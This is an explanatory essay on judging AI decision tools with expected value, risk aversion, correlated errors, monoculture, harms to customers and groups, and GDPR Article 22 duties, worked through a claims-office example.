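The average is a good guide for the claims office because the office decides many small, separate cases. With the tool, the reviewer's errors cost an average of $22.60 per claim. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average, is about $174, nearly eight times the average, because errors cost nothing on most claims and $2,000 on a few. Over a year of 10,000 independent claims, errors cost $226,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $17,400, only 8% of the average.

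Suppose the tool also brings a 1% chance each year of a $3 million loss, perhaps because criminals find a way to get fake claims approved in bulk. This risk lowers the office's average net gain by $30,000 a year, from $56,500 to $26,500, so the tool still seems worth having. But if the office has less than $3 million, one such loss would close it. The chance of this within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If 100 such offices bought the tool, they would gain on average, but about ten would close within ten years, and the gains made by the other offices would not help them.

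A defender of expected value can reply that this calculation understates the loss, because an office that closes also loses its future business. If that business is worth another $3 million, the risk costs $60,000 a year and the tool is no longer worth having. The office might also insure itself. A policy that covered the loss for $45,000 a year would leave a safe gain of $11,500. Both replies are good, but some losses cannot be insured, and many organisations would refuse to gamble with their survival even at a fair price.

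Risk aversion means giving large losses more weight than their size in dollars. The usual way to add it to the model is to average the utility of each outcome, meaning how much it matters to the decision-maker, instead of its value in dollars. One common choice is the logarithm of total capital, which makes losing half of one's capital as bad as doubling it is good. For an office with capital *W*, the tool's average utility is

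0.99 × ln(W + $56,500) + 0.01 × ln(W − $2,943,500).

The office should accept the tool if this is higher than ln(W). The table shows the result converted back into dollars as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed yearly sum the office would value as much as the gamble.

| Office's capital | Average yearly gain | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $26,500 | $20,900 |
| $5 million | $26,500 | $11,200 |
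| $3.5 million | $26,500 | −$8,900 |

The same tool is worth buying for the two larger offices but not for the smallest. A different utility function would give different figures, and the choice of function depends on the office's attitude to risk, which testing the tool cannot measure.

The average can also mislead when gains and losses compound, even without a single disaster. Suppose a fund invests all its money on the advice of a trading tool that is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40% each year. The average gain is 5% a year, which would turn $100 into $265 after 20 years. But one good year and one bad year multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a fund with ten of each ends with $35. About three quarters of such funds would end with less than they started with. A fund that risked only a quarter of its money each year would end with $113 after ten good and ten bad years.

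### A cap on the probability of ruin

Managers who don't want to choose a utility function can use a simpler rule: pick the option with the highest net value per year among those for which

probability that losses exceed capital within T years ≤ a chosen limit.

If the probability of ruin over ten years can be at most 1%, the yearly probability must be below about 0.1%. The tool above exceeds that by a factor of ten. The office might still be able to use it with a daily limit on automatic payments, which would stop a fraud before it reached $3 million.

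The rule is crude. It rejects a tool with a 1.1% chance of ruin however large the gain, and accepts one with a 0.9% chance for a trivial gain. It can also count a risk against a tool when the baseline carries a similar one, for instance because the same criminals could fool an unaided reviewer.

The probability of a disaster that has never happened is harder to estimate. If 20 offices have each used the tool for five years without a disaster, that is 100 office-years of experience. Even if each office had a 3% risk of disaster per year, that record would still occur about one time in 20. To rule out a risk above 0.1% with the same confidence, the vendor would need about 3,000 office-years without a disaster. For rare disasters, a limit on the losses the tool can cause is therefore more dependable than an estimate of how often it will fail.

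### Errors that occur together

Suppose an office has ten reviewers, each of whom has one disastrous month every ten years. In a typical year, one reviewer has a bad month, which affects a tenth of that month's claims. If a single tool handles every claim and fails equally often, the average number of errors is the same, but the office has nine normal years and then a month in which the failure affects all of the claims.

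A little correlation between errors is enough to widen the spread. If *n* is the number of frauds, *m* the share missed and ρ the correlation between misses on any two frauds, then

variance of frauds missed = n × m(1 − m) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 500 frauds a year and a miss rate of 15%, the office misses 75 a year on average. If the misses are independent, the standard deviation is 8 frauds, or $16,000. If the correlation between misses, ρ, is just 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 41 frauds, or $81,000, which is more than the tool's yearly net gain.

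In a normal month, the reviewer with the tool catches about 35 of 42 frauds. If a fault made this reviewer miss every fraud for one month, that month would cost about $71,000 more than usual, turning the year's net gain of $56,500 into a loss of about $14,000.

Correlation doesn't change the average, so this weakens the case for the tool less than it might seem to. If the fault occurs once every five years, it costs about $14,200 a year and leaves a gain of $42,300. It would have to occur in four years out of five to cancel the gain. The tool is still worth buying for an office that can survive a bad year.

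However, the office may not see the fault before it buys the tool. A two-month pilot has about a 97% chance of missing a fault that occurs once every five years, so the average measured in the pilot will usually be too high. The loss also grows until somebody notices the fault. Six months of missed frauds would cost $425,000, more than seven years' net gain. Robohub gives YouTube's trouble with advertisers as an example of a delayed penalty. The cost of many earlier errors became apparent only when brands noticed their adverts next to hate videos.

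Simple monitoring could prevent most of this loss. The reviewer normally catches about eight frauds a week and would catch none by chance in only about one week in 4,000. If the office investigated after one such week, the fault would cost about $16,000. A reviewer who ignored the faulty tool would limit the loss to $12,500 a month if they had kept the skill to catch 70% of frauds unaided.

Errors can also occur together across organisations. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same scoring rule. Society can be worse off than with noisier, independent judgements, even though the rule may look best to each decision-maker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that when institutions share a model, their errors become perfectly correlated, which removes the benefit of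 having several decision-makers.

Suppose five insurers each wrongly refuse 8% of honest applicants. An honest applicant who tries all five is wrongly refused 0.4 times on average, whether or not the insurers share a tool. If their errors are independent, all five refuse about three honest applicants in a million. If they use the same tool on the same information, all five refuse the same 8%, who then can't buy insurance anywhere. This harm wouldn't show up in any single insurer's accounts.

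Monoculture also has benefits. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites work by Peng and Garg (2024) on markets that match applicants with places, where a shared evaluation can help applicants identify viable matches but makes outcomes much more variable for high-risk individuals.

A second tool bought to check the first may miss many of the same cases. If each tool misses 20% of frauds, 4% get past both when their errors are independent, and 20% when their errors are identical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes across three datasets, and that this affects systems in which one model judges another's work.

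Researchers dispute how much of this agreement is excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of monoculture can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. For example, two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions should both be wrong on 1% if their errors are independent. If they are both wrong on 2%, their errors seem related. But if half of the questions are easy and neither model gets them wrong, each model gets 20% of the hard ones wrong, and independent errors on the hard ones would make both models wrong on 2% of all questions.

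The claims office doesn't have to settle that dispute, because it loses $2,000 whenever both tools miss a fraud, whether the cause is a shared flaw or a difficult claim. It needs to know only the rate at which both miss. It may also be able to lower that rate without losing accuracy, because many tasks have equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

### Gains for the office, losses for its customers

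People who choose a tool are seldom among those it wrongly flags. When the claims office holds an honest claim, the customer loses $400. Counting that loss reverses the verdict on giving the reviewer the tool, as already shown, and also the verdicts on using the tool alone and on selective review. The table assumes that selective review keeps 80% of the reviewer's improvement in both error rates.

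| Arrangement | Office's yearly gain | Extra honest claims held | Customers' yearly loss | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with tool | $56,500 | 285 | $114,000 | −$57,500 |
| Tool alone | $67,500 | 475 | $190,000 | −$122,500 |
| Tool, with review of the least certain 30% | $98,700 | 323 | $129,200 | −$30,500 |

The natural reply is that the equation works once it includes everybody's costs. The office could add customers' costs to its own by paying $400 to each customer whose honest claim it held. It would then bear the whole cost of its errors and have no reason to buy a tool that did more harm than good.

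A positive total doesn't mean the customers have been compensated, though. If the office gained $120,000, the combined result for the first arrangement would favour the tool by $6,000, but the customers would still be $114,000 worse off. Someone who thinks the office should not profit at its customers' expense can accept every figure in the calculation and still object. To answer this objection, the office would have to actually compensate the customers, because merely being able to do so leaves them no better off.

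### When errors fall mostly on one group

An average error rate can conceal a much higher rate for some people. Suppose a fifth of the office's customers send documents in a foreign language, which the tool reads badly. The overall false positive rate is still 8%, as before, but it is now made up as follows:

| Customer's documents | Honest claims | Held by reviewer alone | Held by reviewer with tool |
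|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | 1,900 | 95 (5%) | 456 (24%) |
| Local language | 7,600 | 380 (5%) | 304 (4%) |
| **All** | **9,500** | **475 (5%)** | **760 (8%)** |

Customers with local documents are $30,400 a year better off with the tool, and those with foreign documents are $144,400 worse off. The gap could be wider. Robohub notes that errors may be more likely to affect vulnerable people, who suffer more from each one, and that organisations may be less likely to detect them. If a held claim costs a customer with foreign documents $800 instead of $400, the combined loss to the office and its customers rises from $57,500 to $201,900.

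Splitting the average can also show a better option. If fraud is equally common in both groups and the tool catches it equally well, the tool's net value to the office is $17.45 per claim with local documents and −$1.55 per claim with foreign ones. The office should therefore let the reviewer decide the 2,000 foreign-language claims without the tool. The office's yearly gain would rise by $3,100 to $59,600, and no group of customers would be worse off than before the office adopted the tool.

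The interests of the office and its customers won't always coincide like this. If a missed fraud cost $3,000, using the tool on the foreign-language claims would gain the office $11,900 a year while costing those customers $144,400. The equation can be used to calculate both amounts and to give extra weight to losses for people who are already badly off, but it doesn't determine how large that weight should be.

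Equal error rates would not guarantee equal harm. Two customers may wait equally long for the money to repair a car, but only one may lose a job because of the delay. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that its harms depend on the organisation using it.

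Public agencies face the same problem with much higher stakes. In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) recalls that the Dutch government presented its childcare benefits fraud system as objective risk scoring that would replace caseworkers' discretion. O'Sullivan argues that such systems often build in bias instead of removing it. The opinion piece doesn't estimate error costs, but it shows why an agency should measure errors by group before it describes a tool as objective.

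### Duties that a gain cannot outweigh

Some people think certain decisions require an explanation, or a human decision-maker, even if a machine would produce better results on average. On this view, a person who loses a benefit or a job has a claim to be heard by someone who can change the decision, and savings for other people don't cancel that claim, just as a court can't skip a trial because trials are expensive.

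The ethicists Mainz, Munch and Bjerring examine cost-effectiveness directly in *Cost-effectiveness and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, they discuss the related question of whether AI systems must be more transparent than people before it is morally permissible to use them. If people often can't explain their own decisions well, a duty to explain should count against the human baseline as well as the tool.

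European law already includes duties of this kind. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, EU or national law authorises them, or the person gives explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

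European regulators' guidelines require meaningful human involvement, so adding a reviewer who approves every score makes no legal difference. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The claims office's decisions could therefore fall under Article 22 if its reviewer follows the tool almost every time. A 2025 ruling by the same court requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that considers these a trade secret can't refuse to explain them without putting that claim to an authority or a court.

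Breaches can be expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, notes in *Automated decisions* (2026) that blocked drivers could not earn money through the platform. Uber has appealed. It called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human review, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

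The law may change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. Barczentewicz, a critic of how regulators interpret the GDPR, reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that a May 2026 draft by the EU's member states restored the existing wording, a person's "right not to be subject" to such decisions. According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. The present Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a final text. Britain, by contrast, has permitted most significant automated decisions since February 2026, as long as safeguards are in place.

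### Duties as constraints

A duty doesn't need a price to enter the model. It can be a constraint, which removes some options before the office compares the rest:

choose the option with the highest net value per year among those that respect the duty.

Meyer similarly separates tasks that laws or regulations assign to people from tasks that an organisation assigns by comparing costs and benefits.

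Suppose a person at the claims office must make every decision to hold a claim. This rules out using the tool alone. It also rules out selective review, because the tool would hold some claims with high confidence and no one would check them. The office could instead let the tool pay claims by itself and send the reviewer all 1,350 claims that the tool would hold. At eight minutes each, these reviews cost $10,800 a year. If the reviewer releases half of the 950 honest claims and mistakenly releases 20 of the 400 fraudulent ones, the office gains $64,200 a year over its current practice.

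Without the constraint, selective review was the most profitable arrangement, at $98,700, so respecting the duty costs the office at most $34,500 a year. Customers do much better, because the office would hold 475 honest claims, the same number the unaided reviewer holds now, and their extra losses disappear. When customers' losses are counted, this arrangement is better than any of the three in the earlier table. A reviewer who approved every hold would produce none of these benefits and would probably not satisfy Article 22.

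Treating the duty as an ordinary cost could give a different answer. If breaking the rule carried a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine would be $20,000 a year. An office that subtracted this from its gain would break the rule to save $34,500. Treating the duty as a constraint prevents this, as people who believe in the duty want.

Constraints also have a problem, because an absolute duty sets no limit on what other people may have to give up for it. Suppose a hospital's tool finds five more cancers per 1,000 patients when it decides alone than when a doctor makes the final decision. A rule that a doctor must always decide would mean missing those five cancers. The model can calculate this number, but patients and lawmakers have to decide whether the right to a human decision justifies it.
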